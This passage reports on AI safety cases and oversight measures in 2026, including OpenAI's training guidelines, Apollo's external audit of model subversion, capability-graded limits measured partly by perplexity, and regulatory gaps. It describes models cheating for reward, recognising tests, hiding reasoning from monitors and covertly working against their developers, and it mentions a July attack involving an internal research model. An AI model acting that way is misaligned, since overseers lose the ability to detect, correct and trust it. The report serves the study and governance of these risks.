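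The definition of a safety case that Anthropic adopted in 2024 from the UK's AI Safety Institute requires an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A model released for general use has no given application or environment. A training run takes place on the developer's own computers, so its environment is much easier to define. In this respect, a safety case suits training better than the finished product.

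OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training on 29 September 2026. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the company treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines tell developers to stop rewarding models for cheating, to keep records that agents can't alter, and to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, with limits that block further progress if exceeded. They don't cover the use of models inside or outside the company.

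By 18 November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers. It also says OpenAI should train its most capable models without live internet access.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is to complement its safety cases, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. It will assess four claims, each with its own weak point:

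| Claim | Where the evidence is weakest |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Reviewers would have to find every case in an enormous amount of training data |
| Demanding tests do not provoke subversion | The model may recognise the tests |
| Models have not attempted it during internal use | The records may be incomplete, and a new version may differ |
| The reasoning behind it would be detectable | A later model may reveal less of its reasoning |

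The claims partly support one another. For example, a clean record of internal use is stronger evidence if monitors can detect the reasoning behind subversion. Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. This arrangement is more independent than a company's own case, but thezvi points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

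*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by safety engineers at the University of York, finds significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have sketched, and offers lessons from established assurance. York also developed AMLAS, so its researchers have a stake in defending their own tradition. Their criticism still suggests that AI developers may be reinventing parts of the safety-case method badly.

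### Grading by capability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To cross the first, they would have to be able to reliably monitor the model's behaviour.

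This resembles an assurance level, except that it would depend on how capable the model is instead of how severe a failure would be, which makes sense when nobody knows what people will use the model for. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

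$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, perplexity is 4, as if the model had to choose among four equally likely words each time. A lower figure means better prediction. But perplexity has no direct link to harm, much as a miss rate per frame doesn't show how many signs a system will miss. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values.

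The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Existing law may not cover the stage at which the July incident happened. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with California's law on the most capable models and the European Union's AI Act. The framework's risk processes apply to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the July attack.
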